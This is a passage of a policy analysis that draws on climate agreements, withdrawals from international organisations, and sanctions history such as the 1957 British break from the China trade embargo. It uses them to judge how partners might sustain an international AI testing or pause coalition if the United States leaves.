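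Conditional promises, in which members offer deeper cuts if a newcomer joins, made clubs larger but also more dependent on the United States. The average loss rose to 12 points, and at one fairly high value of market access, between four and nine other large emitters also dropped out. In a few scenarios where the United States did not join, China and the EU offered India the promises they would otherwise have made to the United States, and India joined as a result.

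Payments to newcomers worked best. An EU that spent $66 billion on them could gather 51 actors with 63 per cent of emissions, and the result was the same whether the United States was a follower or an outsider. Few clubs passed 50 per cent of emissions without either the United States or such payments.

Sprinz and colleagues assumed that members always comply, so they could not detect members that stay in a club but stop complying. They also compared fully formed clubs with and without the United States, and did not examine a club that forms around the United States and then loses it. The previous section's example suggests that this comparison may overstate the damage from a US departure, since a government that has already invested in joining will accept conditions that would deter a newcomer.

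### Do voters want their governments to retaliate?

Neither model shows how strongly real countries reciprocate. Surveys provide partial evidence by showing whether voters want their government to copy others. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) examined answers from 26 countries and found that most respondents did not. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank survey of 16 countries, 86 per cent favoured action whether or not other governments reached a deal, and only 8 per cent wanted to act solely if the others did. Respondents who expected energy prices to rise were at least as willing to act alone as those who did not.

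Tingley and Tomz asked 708 American adults, recruited online, how their country should respond to five levels of fossil fuel use abroad. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 if other countries held steady, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries burned more. After a small increase abroad, 7 per cent wanted the United States to do less and 9 per cent wanted it to do more.

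If governments behaved like these respondents, they would strengthen their pledges when a leader did, but would not weaken them when the leader weakened its own. A coalition would fare better than if its members copied the leader in both directions, but the leader's exit would still do harm. The simulation runs closest to this pattern are those in which pledges can never weaken. Even in those runs, a two-term American absence cut the share that succeeded from 0.64 to 0.12 per cent, partly because increases that the United States would have encouraged never happened.

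Respondents were more willing to punish a polluter in other ways. Half of them read about a country that had said it would cut its fossil fuel use and then increased it, and 37 per cent of this group wanted to end trade with it. The share was 51 per cent in the other half, who read that the country had signed a treaty. Smaller partners cannot easily end trade with the leading state, because they need its market. The sample was also American, and 53 per cent of it were Democrats, so the results provide little direct evidence about people in smaller countries.

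A larger experiment, *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019), found a similar result. It surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Randomly chosen groups first received different information about coal use at home and abroad. Each person then chose five times between two possible climate agreements that differed in cost, membership and legal force. In one comparison, news that Britain was burning more coal lowered the probability of support for the most popular agreement by 0.12, but it stayed above 0.75. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour. That matches an earlier survey experiment in China, *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?* (Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, 2016), which found strong support for acting alone.

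This is weaker evidence about a leader's exit than the title suggests. American coal use was falling, so Chinese respondents did not learn of an American failure. China and the United States are the two largest emitters, so voters in a small country may reasonably feel their own cuts matter less. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer also acknowledge that burning less coal cleans the local air, which gives people a reason to support cuts whatever other countries do.

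Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran the most direct test in Argentina at the time of the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026). They randomly gave people news of the American exit, information about a possible Argentine exit, or background on the agreement. News of the American exit slightly lowered concern about climate change but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement. Information about a possible Argentine exit did reduce support.

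The researchers found the same domestic effect in the United States. In early January 2025, people who read that their country would probably leave the agreement became less supportive of it. When the researchers contacted some of them again after Trump's announcement, support among Republicans had dropped by 9.3 points. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other events that month could explain part of the drop. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports an earlier experiment with a consistent result, in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls if their government had joined the Paris Agreement.

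Voters in partner countries seem to follow their own leaders rather than the US government. This protects a coalition only while those leaders want to stay. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Trump, and the Argentine results suggest that if he chose to leave, some of the public would come to support the decision.

### Leaders in the laboratory

In laboratory games, participants make decisions with small sums of real money instead of stating opinions. In a public-goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In the relevant versions, one player contributes first and the others see the amount. In *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) combined the results of many such games and found that followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives. In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf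 and Kölpin (2023) compared games that have a leader with games in which everyone contributes at once, and found that groups with a leader gave more and that the advantage lasted.

If followers kept giving 79 per cent of what their leader gave, a leader who cut its contribution from 10 to 2 would reduce theirs from 7.9 to 1.6. But both studies measure what a leader adds, not what remains when a generous leader stops. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found in repeated games that a leader's early contributions shape what followers expect, and that followers later give more weight to one another's behaviour. So a leader who defects in the tenth round may do less harm than one who defects in the first, if the followers have been contributing well.

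The effect also shrinks when the players differ, as countries do. Yu and Kocher (2020) gave players unequal benefits from the shared pot and found that leadership raised contributions only a little. In the laboratory game in *Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, players in the role of large countries limited their emissions. Those in the role of small countries did not follow and stayed close to the level that was best for them individually, so they would have had little restraint to give up if the large countries had defected.

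### What partners did after Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries. The United States had signed it but never ratified it, so when Bush rejected it in 2001, he reversed US policy but did not withdraw from the treaty. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017) recount in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* that the EU took over as leader and the treaty came into force in 2005. They also note that American inaction gave China and India a convenient excuse for their own growing emissions. Australia announced in 2002 that it would not ratify either, and ratified only after a change of government in 2007. Canada ratified, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in December 2011. Its environment minister complained that the treaty did not cover the United States or China, though withdrawing also spared Canada from having to buy emissions credits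 to make up the shortfall. No country had withdrawn by the end of 2010, so a study that ended then would have missed Canada's withdrawal.

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after 2017. The other G20 members called the agreement "irreversible", and Canada gave more to the UN's climate science panel to make up for lost American funding. Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also reaffirmed their support, according to USC Dornsife. But that first exit was an easy test for partners, because the treaty's rules delayed it until November 2020, more than three years after Trump's announcement, and the new president reversed it within months.

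The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is harder on smaller partners than the first, because it took effect after one year, on 27 January 2026, and because it shows that the first was not an accident. *If the endangerment finding structurally hampers US climate policy*, published in mid-2025 in Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, describes early signs of how other countries were responding. The United States was still the only country to have left. But Indonesia's climate envoy had called it unfair to expect Indonesia to act if the United States did not, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had said he wanted to leave, and a party in New Zealand's governing coalition had raised the possibility of leaving. Argentina had already pulled its delegation out of the UN climate talks in November 2024, although its foreign minister told The Washington Post that the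 government had made no decision on the agreement itself.

Only about 20 countries had submitted new pledges by mid-2025, after a February deadline that the UN later moved to September, and the EU could not agree on its own. By the UN climate conference that November, more than 100 had done so, including the EU and China. High energy prices and worries about industry also held the EU back, so the delay can't confidently be attributed to American policy. USC Dornsife instead cites the July 2025 joint statement in which China and the EU promised to strengthen their targets. Their emissions in the 2030s will be a better guide than that declaration.

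### Domestic motives and foreign money

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf predicted much of this in 2017. They argued that governments make climate pledges mainly for domestic reasons: voter demand, air pollution, the risk of relying on imported fuel, and the chance to profit from clean technology. The price of solar panels had fallen by more than 60 per cent between 2009 and 2016, and an American exit did not raise it. In terms of Sælen's model, they thought reciprocity was low. If so, partners' ambition changes little when the leader leaves or returns.

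They expected the trouble to come from finance. The United States had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt, and had paid $1 billion. The unpaid $2 billion was about a fifth of the fund's budget. Many poorer countries had made part of their pledges conditional on such help, so a shortage could eventually weaken those pledges too.

The first part of the finance prediction was too pessimistic for a time. When the fund next asked for contributions, in October 2019, 27 countries promised about $9.8 billion without the United States, nearly as much as the fund had first raised with American help. This is among the clearest cases of regrouping in the climate record, because the partners replaced the leader's money as well as its public advocacy. However, rich countries as a group met their 2020 goal of providing $100 billion a year in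 climate finance two years late.

The second exit came with much deeper funding cuts. The European Center for Populism Studies (2026) places it alongside the gutting of USAID, the American aid agency, and the end of American funding for many other international programmes. Resources reports that South Africa lost American money it had counted on to close coal-fired power stations. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, offered to help cover the shortfall in the UN climate secretariat's budget, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but a donor on that scale cannot replace an aid agency. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's warning about conditional pledges may therefore prove right later than they expected.

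Their account implies that if countries pledge only what suits them at home, the agreement survives an exit partly because it demands so little. The title of a 2024 laboratory study, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, supports this. The Kyoto Protocol demanded more, and Canada withdrew from it.

### From emissions to AI

These experiments can establish how people react to one piece of news when everything else stays the same. Cabinet members, by contrast, hear from industry, the finance ministry and perhaps Washington, and they have to bear the consequences of their decisions. A survey respondent gives up nothing by supporting an agreement, and a laboratory player risks a few dollars. Governments' public statements can also differ from their decisions. Indonesia's envoy argued publicly for reciprocity while the country remained a member.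 Conversely, ministers could praise an agreement while cutting its budget.

The climate results apply less well to a pause than to AI testing, because a pause is close to a weakest-link good, which depends on the country that contributes least. The United States also has a far larger share of frontier AI development than of the world's emissions. It produces between a ninth and a seventh of emissions, so the other countries can still address most of the problem when it leaves. Emissions cuts also bring cleaner air and cheaper energy to the country that makes them, while a country with its own AI developers would lose income by pausing and get few such side benefits.

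Reciprocity matters a great deal in Sælen's model, but it would make no difference to a weakest-link benefit while the United States was absent. Partners could not make up for the absence either, because a longer pause on AI development in one country does not slow developers in another. In the climate case, a tonne of carbon has the same effect wherever it comes from, so the 9 per cent of Americans who wanted to cut more when foreigners burned more could offset some of the damage.

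## Statistics on exits from treaties and international organisations

Kyoto and Paris are only two famous cases. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have counted both well-known and obscure withdrawals from formal international organisations. Others have counted exits from treaties, and American exits in particular.

### How often organisations die after an exit

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909, when the first of them died, to 2014. An organisation qualifies if it has at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. It dies when it drops below three members, goes ten years without a plenary or dissolves its secretariat. Mergers and replacements don't count as deaths, so the GATT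 did not die when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. By this definition, 136 organisations died, about a quarter of the 532.

An organisation counts as surviving in these figures if it keeps an office open and meets once a decade, however little its members do, so the figures do not show declines in members' activity.

Only 7 per cent of the international organisations that died had previously had a member withdraw, and only 13 per cent of withdrawals were ever followed by the organisation's death. After 40 per cent of withdrawals, the state later rejoined.

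The two researchers then used a survival model to estimate how an event changes an organisation's risk of dying in the following year. They allowed for each organisation's region, purpose and size, and for the world wars. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers of that risk, where 1 means no change and 2 means the risk doubles.

| Who announced an exit | Risk of death the next year | 95 per cent range |
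|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| Each additional member leaving in the same year | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read the top row as support for their view that an average exit does not endanger an organisation. They found no effect, but the data are compatible with anything from a large fall in risk to a sixfold rise, so the result does not establish that there is none. The result for several members leaving together is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, concluded that a cluster of exits could speed an organisation's demise, but the published article does not draw that conclusion.

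The founder result rests on few cases. Founders left organisations 74 times. On average, 0.7 per cent of organisations end each year, so if exits had no effect, we would expect about 0.5 organisations to end in the year after those 74 exits. A fivefold increase means two or three organisations. Existing trouble may also have caused both the exits and the endings. For example, founders left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, but the end of the Cold War explains both events. The founder result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dated exits from the day they took effect instead of the day they were announced.

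The estimated effect of a powerful member's exit is strangely large, with a coefficient of −37 on a logarithmic scale, which implies that the organisation has almost no chance of dying within a year. Estimates like that usually appear when no organisation in the group dies during the period the model examines. This would be unsurprising here, because even if exits had no effect, fewer than one death would be expected within a year of 100 exits. The researchers report that longer periods give mostly similar results, and a simple count also suggests that organisations usually survive, since 44 of the 51 that lost a powerful member survived and five died. This is decent evidence that such exits rarely kill an organisation, but weak evidence that they help it survive.

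### Reform and return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked through the cases and found that two things mattered to how well an organisation did after losing a rich member: whether that member returned, which about half did, and whether the remaining members reformed the organisation.

The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which lost a quarter of its budget as a result. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, but the United States did not rejoin. South Africa, by contrast, left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s under pressure over apartheid and rejoined in 1993 because of changes in South Africa, not in the organisation.

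A withdrawal is dangerous for an organisation when the organisation does not reform and the departing state does not return. Australia mined 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association ran short of money and members and was defunct by 1997.

In the statistics, too, exits that ended in a return were associated with a lower risk of the organisation ceasing to exist, and permanent exits with a higher risk, though the second result was only borderline significant. Because a state can return only to an organisation that still exists, some of the link between return and survival would appear even if returning members did nothing to help the organisation survive.

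### When the leader is both founder and richest member

The United States is often both a founder and a powerful member, so the findings on these two groups lead to opposite predictions in its case. The study tests them in separate models and gives no estimate for a state that is both. Its definition of a powerful member is also broad. A state qualifies if its economy is among the top fifth or the top three in the organisation, so a fairly poor country can count as powerful in a small organisation.

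The record of American exits is a better guide. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 12 organisations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. None of them ceased to exist, and the United States later rejoined six. The count seems to omit the International Tin Council, which their article mentions elsewhere. The United States and Brazil, both founders, did not sign its new treaty in 1982, and the council ceased to exist in 1990. Even counting the council, American exits have rarely ended an organisation.

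The tin council collapsed mainly because new technology and outside suppliers were pushing down the price of tin, which the council existed to hold up. Members of a group of former French colonies in Africa, which lost several founders before it ended in 1985, had been arguing over its aims and its relations with France. In both cases members doubted the organisation's purpose as well as its finances. An AI testing coalition would be in a similar position if the United States left because it thought the tests were pointless and the partners had begun to agree. If the United States left over money or control, the partners would still want the test results.

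The Network would not qualify for this dataset because it has no founding treaty, and the evidence from organisations with similar traits is mixed. Technical and scientific organisations died at about half the rate of economic ones, but small and young organisations died more often than large and old ones, and all AI bodies are young.

### Alive but weaker

Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, a political scientist at LMU Munich, studied only American exits and how well the institutions worked afterwards. His *ExitUS Dataset* records more than 160 cases since 1945. It includes complete funding cuts and treaties that the United States signed and then refused to ratify, so it covers reversals that don't change an institution's membership.

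In an early analysis of 115 cases, *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) compared the ten years before each exit with the ten years after, or as many years as were available. It counted an institution as resilient only if its membership, its members' commitment and its meetings all held steady or grew. By that test, 65 per cent were resilient, with a higher share among organisations (80 per cent) than agreements (55 per cent).

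His later figures are much gloomier. Heinkelmann-Wild (2025), in *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, sorted 110 cases into three outcomes:

- Other states' support stayed stable in 32 cases (29 per cent).
- The institution survived but decayed in 62 cases (56 per cent).
- The institution failed in 16 cases (14 per cent).

Both counts must cover mostly the same exits, so the drop from 65 to 29 per cent presumably comes from stricter coding. Such a large effect from a change in definition is a reason to distrust any single percentage for how many partners "stay loyal". The newer figures do separate decay from failure, which the survival models cannot do. Decay is the most common outcome, so hollowing out appears to be the usual result when the United States leaves.

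Partners' responses vary widely from case to case. When Trump stopped paying the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) in his first term, other members raised their contributions. When he stopped paying the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, others cut their contributions too, and the agency had to reduce its services. Partners regrouped fully at the WTO, where the US was blocking the appeals court. The EU organised a group of trading powers that set up a substitute.

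In the 2021 analysis, Heinkelmann-Wild found that institutions held up better if they had precise rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce. Each additional powerful state among the remaining members raised the chance of resilience by about 2.5 percentage points. If the United States was still essential to solving the problem, or worked against the institution from outside, the chance fell by about 29 percentage points.

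This last finding is bad news for AI coalitions, since American companies own so many of the models that need testing. But Heinkelmann-Wild judged how essential the United States was in each case from press coverage, think-tank reports and academic studies, some of them presumably written after the outcome was known. An institution that had decayed may therefore have looked more dependent on the United States in hindsight.

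The American record is also hard to apply to AI because states do not leave institutions at random. Heinkelmann-Wild argues that Washington attacks an institution harder the less influence it has there. Trump's first administration demanded reforms but stayed where it could shape decisions, as in NATO and the World Bank. Where it could only block decisions, it stayed and blocked them. It left where it could do neither, as in the UN Human Rights Council. The institutions it left were therefore often ones it had not controlled, and they were probably better able to manage without it. An AI coalition built around American models would be different, so the survival rates above are probably too optimistic for it. But the same pattern suggests that Washington would first make demands of such a coalition rather than leave.

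### What leaving costs the leaver

A leading state might hesitate to leave a treaty if leaving would badly damage its reputation, and its partners would then have less reason to fear its exit. Averell Schmidt measured this damage by testing whether, after a state left a treaty, other states became less willing to ratify (formally bind themselves to) treaties to which the departing state was already a party.

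Schmidt's working paper *Damaged Relations* covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010, with 74,255 ratifications. On 572 occasions, one state left a treaty while the others remained bound. Schmidt analysed only the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty, because later ones might have been reactions to the first.

Ratifications rise and fall for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Schmidt used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among the treaty's remaining members with the change among states that never belonged to it. His illustration has two remaining members and four non-members. The members each join the leaver in an average of 1.5 other treaties before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. Schmidt would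 therefore attribute only the members' additional fall of 0.5 to the exit.

For the real data, he matched members with non-members that had similar trade, political systems and past cooperation with the state that left. Over the seven years from the exit, members' ratifications fell by 7.9 per cent relative to non-members', and the non-members' behaviour did not change. He also ran the analysis with a fictitious exit two years before the real one and found no fall, which suggests that relations were not already deteriorating. Some unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain part of the result.

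An average treaty has about 25 members. Over seven years, they would otherwise have ratified 368 agreements together with the country that left, but they ratified about 29 fewer, or roughly one fewer per member. That is a real loss, but hardly enough to restrain a superpower.

The effect was larger when the leaver was a major power, when the treaty had 20 or more members and when it was the charter of an international organisation. After exits from economic and security treaties, members also held back on human rights and environmental agreements, but exits from human rights and environmental treaties did much less harm outside their own fields. In *Damaged Relations*, his summary of the published article, Schmidt (2023) reports the same pattern. An AI agreement would touch both trade and security, so a broken one might well reduce cooperation in other fields.

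Because outsiders also knew about the exits and did not react, Schmidt concludes that the damage comes more from broken relationships than from a general reputation for unreliability. If he is right, a leading state that returned to AI cooperation would find its former partners warier than countries it had never let down. A new president might not help much, since the effect varied little with changes of leadership. France was an exception. After President de Gaulle took the country out of a NATO treaty in 1966, its allies ratified fewer agreements with it until he died in 1970, and ratifications were back to normal by 1972.

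Schmidt's figures do not show whether the remaining members kept complying with a treaty after another member left. His later article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024), comes closer to answering this. Schmidt argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that they can keep cooperating, while the resulting bad feeling slows negotiations on other treaties. Reform suggests that the treaty is still active, though members can reform a treaty by asking less of one another.

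Evidence on organisations also shows that the penalty for leaving is modest. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), a chapter of their book on exits, finds that analysts rate states that leave as greater political risks, and that these states become less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. States that left economic organisations suffered little material loss on average. The Security Council penalty cannot apply to the United States, which has a permanent seat.

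### Do others follow?

How likely one state's exit is to prompt others depends on how powerful that state is. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that their earlier work, from 2019 and 2025, identified contagion as one of the main drivers of withdrawal, along with a government's preferences drifting away from those of other members. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes most exits as one-offs, but further exits become more likely when an economically or politically powerful state leaves.

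The main example is again UNIDO, which Britain left in 2012. Eight more countries had followed by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Britain and Denmark had both continued to support UNIDO after the American exit. UNIDO still exists, so it counts as a success in the survival statistics.

Even here, contagion may not be the whole explanation. Portugal and Greece were in deep financial trouble in those years and had their own reasons to save the membership fees. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s after an austerity budget, without following another country. In other clusters, countries left for a shared political reason. Eastern European governments quit several UN agencies between 1949 and 1952 as the Cold War set in, and whaling countries left the International Whaling Commission after it agreed in 1982 to ban commercial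 whaling.

Exits can also deter other countries from leaving. Walter (2021), in *Brexit Domino?*, argues that voters judge whether leaving would be feasible or desirable for their own country by watching what happens to one that leaves. An exit can therefore encourage or deter others, depending on how smoothly it goes. Britain's long and costly departure from the EU seems to have deterred others, since support for integration rose in other member states.

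The remaining members therefore face a trade-off, because generous terms preserve some cooperation with the leaver but make leaving look attractive to everyone else. The EU could be strict with Britain because it was much larger. Smaller partners lack that advantage over the United States, and a coalition that depended on American AI models would be under pressure to offer generous terms. It would then have to deter other members from leaving in some other way, for example by reserving test results for members.

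### Leaving and coming back

Nearly all these statistics treat an exit as a single event. Few cases resemble the volatility that AI partners have faced, and the best known is UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The United States announced its exit in 1983, returned in 2003 and stopped paying its dues in 2011 while still a member. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and announced a third exit in 2025, effective 31 December 2026.

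The United States rejoined UNESCO as much for its own political reasons as because of changes at UNESCO. By 2003 UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring, but, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out, the Bush administration also wanted international support for the Iraq war. Twenty years later, the Biden administration cited better management at UNESCO and did not want China to set standards while the United States was absent.

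UNESCO had a severe financial crisis after it lost American money, which had once made up over 20 per cent of its budget, but it then adjusted. In LMU's interview *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild says the American share was down to about 8 per cent by the time the United States rejoined under Biden. The third American exit should therefore hurt UNESCO much less than the earlier ones. He thinks organisations that had already been through an American exit were better prepared in 2025 than others.

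American funding for UNFPA is perhaps the closest match to AI policy, though membership data don't capture it. Every Republican president since Ronald Reagan has cut it off, as Heinkelmann-Wild notes, and Democratic presidents have restored it. After four decades of this, UNFPA's other donors know roughly when the next reversal could come and can plan for it, which was not possible with an export order that lasted 18 days. UNFPA and UNESCO also mostly needed money, which any rich state can supply, unlike early access to American models.

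Threats to withdraw add to the uncertainty because states carry out only about one in ten of them, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's estimate. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and dropped the threat. A smaller state would waste a lot of effort if it prepared for every threatened exit, but ignoring all threats would leave it unprepared for the few that are carried out.

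### Sixty-six bodies at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Al Majalla's *Trump's retreat from multilateralism throws up a host of challenges* lists 31 UN entities and 35 others, and describes the decision as an attack on the order that Washington built after the Second World War.

By the definitions that political scientists use, only six of the bodies on the US withdrawal list are formal intergovernmental organisations, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in Good Authority. Leaving six would still be a record, since the United States had left 18 in its entire history and never more than two in one year, but it belongs to about 90. Some of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there is nothing to withdraw from. Others are small and practical, such as an agreement on fighting piracy in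 Asia and groups that collect market data on cotton, lead and zinc, which American producers use (The Nation, 2026). The United States is staying in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank. *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026) describes the administration's record as mixed across institutions and issues rather than a plain rejection of international cooperation.

It is too early to measure how the partners have responded. Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice, so some of the exits may only just have taken effect. Heinkelmann-Wild looks at the ten years after an exit where he can, and less than one year has passed since this announcement. The World Health Organization (WHO), which Trump decided to leave a year earlier, offers an early indication. Its remaining members have since agreed a pandemic treaty, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest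 that they might not have done so with the United States in the negotiations. They also expect the loss of American contributions to shrink the WHO's programmes.

European governments are best placed to fill the gap left by the United States, but they have done less than before. They led the defence of abandoned institutions during Trump's first term, and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026), in *The West Must Act Decisively*, calls such support crucial to how well those institutions held up. He told LMU that by December 2025 Europe's practical support had fallen behind its rhetoric. He blames the rise of right-wing populists, the economic damage of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which has diverted money to defence. The war has also made European governments afraid to provoke the United States, which they rely on for security. An AI coalition continuing without Washington would need money and political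 support from many of the same governments.

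## Sanctions cases: the Cold War embargo, Iran and Russia

European governments now do less to rescue institutions that the United States has left, but since 2022 they have given up far larger sums in trade with Russia, and have kept doing so through several changes in American policy. Sanctions are limits on trade or finance meant to make another state change its behaviour. They test partners harder than membership of an organisation does, because each partner loses sales every year and foreign competitors can take them.

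### Why partners join

Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, examined 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and studied four episodes closely, including the Siberian pipeline dispute. One state usually starts the sanctions and then has to recruit others, who would rather keep trading and leave the sanctions to the leader. The leader can threaten them or offer them something in return, but they will join only if they believe the threat or offer. They also have to worry that the leader will drop the sanctions after they have lost the trade.

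Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that a leader becomes more believable if it chooses sanctions that hurt its own economy and works through an international organisation, since both make a later retreat embarrassing. She found that costly sanctions were associated with high levels of cooperation. She also found that each state that joined made others more likely to join, which made the size of any one coalition very hard to predict. In her illustrative estimates, the 95 per cent range for coalition size always went as low as one country.

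Martin acknowledged that sanctions may never start without a leader, in which case a list of sanctions would include no leaderless coalitions. Her cases therefore show what a committed leader adds, but they are a poor guide to what partners do after the leader reverses policy. Her argument does imply that a leader that has just dropped its own costly sanctions should find it hard to recruit partners for the next ones.

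Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, summarises three routes to joint sanctions in Martin's theory. States may each want the sanctions anyway, a powerful state may force others to join, or all may gain from cooperating while each is tempted to cheat, so that they need an institution to hold them to their commitments. These routes suggest different behaviour after the leading state reverses policy. Partners that wanted the sanctions anyway should continue them, and partners that joined under pressure should stop when the pressure ends. Where everyone is tempted to cheat, much depends on whether the institution still works.

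### Why a large coalition can do worse than one state

Getting partners to join is useful only if joint sanctions work better than unilateral ones. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) started from the finding, in at least four studies, that the most successful cases had the least cooperation. Drezner tested 110 cases from a dataset covering 1914 to 1990. The leading state got no cooperation in 61 of them and significant cooperation in only ten.

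His results suggested that coalitions fail because of problems with enforcement. He found no support for the ideas that they fail because they form over the hardest disputes or because their members cannot agree to compromise with the target. Sanctions with many participants but no international organisation behind them won smaller concessions than sanctions by a single state. The table shows the effects on the target's concessions implied by his coefficients, compared with a state acting alone and with everything else equal. The units have no natural meaning, so only the relative sizes matter.

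| Cooperation from other states | No organisation behind the sanctions | An organisation behind them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

On these estimates, an organisation mainly prevents a large coalition from doing badly. Even with significant cooperation, a coalition with an organisation does only slightly better than a state acting alone. The comparison slightly understates how well coalitions do, because it holds constant the economic damage to the target, and coalitions do more damage. Targets lost an average of 3.6 per cent of national income when cooperation was significant and 1.0 per cent when there was none. Allowing for this difference would reduce the estimated disadvantage of cooperating without an organisation by about a quarter.

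Drezner's explanation is that targets wait for loose coalitions to break up. Partners face growing pressure from their own exporters, and once one resumes trade, the others see less reason to keep their sanctions. An organisation helps mainly by reassuring each member that the rest are still taking part. It also gives ministers an excuse to resist lobbying at home. But his measure of cooperation records what partners committed to at the start, not how many later broke those commitments, so his statistics support the explanation only indirectly.

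Drezner's warning against coalitions in general now looks too strong. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a newer dataset of 888 cases and found that joint sanctions succeed more often than sanctions by one state, particularly on security issues. Walentek reports the same result from an update with 1,412 cases. Organisations still mattered in the newer data when the sanctions had several aims. Walentek's own tests found that states were more likely to impose sanctions together if they had a record of complying with earlier ones and had spent years in the same organisation. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014), Bryan Early sets out a theory, developed with Robert Spice, that small bodies such as the EU secure their members' cooperation better than the UN does.

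### Britain and the China list, 1957

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up COCOM, a committee in Paris that kept a list of strategic goods its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Each item needed unanimous agreement. In 1952, during the Korean War, the members added a longer list for China, and the extra restrictions became known as the China differential. The United States went further and banned all its trade with China.

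Japan bore much of the burden of the embargo. Before the war it had done about a third of its trade with China, and now it had to buy iron ore and coal from across the Pacific in dollars, which it lacked. A separate agreement with Washington held it to stricter controls than the Europeans faced until 1954, when the Americans began to release it from them. Britain sold little to China, but its manufacturers hoped for orders worth £50 million to £100 million a year, and members of Parliament complained that the government was refusing licences for goods such as pumps for coal mines.

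The American reversal was only partial. In 1954 the United States agreed to relax the embargo list for the Soviet Union but insisted on keeping the one for China. British firms could now sell goods to the Soviet Union that they could not sell to China, although the Soviet Union was free to pass them on. In April 1957, according to a news report of the time, *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, the United States offered to ease the China list as well, but it also proposed tighter controls on the Soviet bloc in Europe. The offer did not satisfy Britain, and by late May the Press's *TRADE WITH CHINA* (1957) was reporting that Britain might act alone.

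In January 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain had to consult its allies before any relaxation of the embargo, but he also said that the procedure for exceptions "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957). On 30 May he announced that Britain would use the same list for China as for the Soviet bloc. Goods on both lists stayed under embargo. An opposition member complained that the talks had taken more than three years. Lloyd said that other countries in the embargo had been waiting for Britain's decision and that he expected most of them to follow it (Hansard, 1957). Most did, including Japan in July.

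This is contagion among partners, and the leader did not start it. The US Defense Department wanted limited penalties against Britain, but President Eisenhower refused and told reporters that he saw little advantage in the differential. He had already told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, much the same in private, so the British government knew the risk was small. In June, Macmillan wrote to thank him for keeping things quiet (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). He also complained about American limits on imports of woollen cloth, imposed six days before Lloyd's announcement, and said that Britain could not live without its exports.

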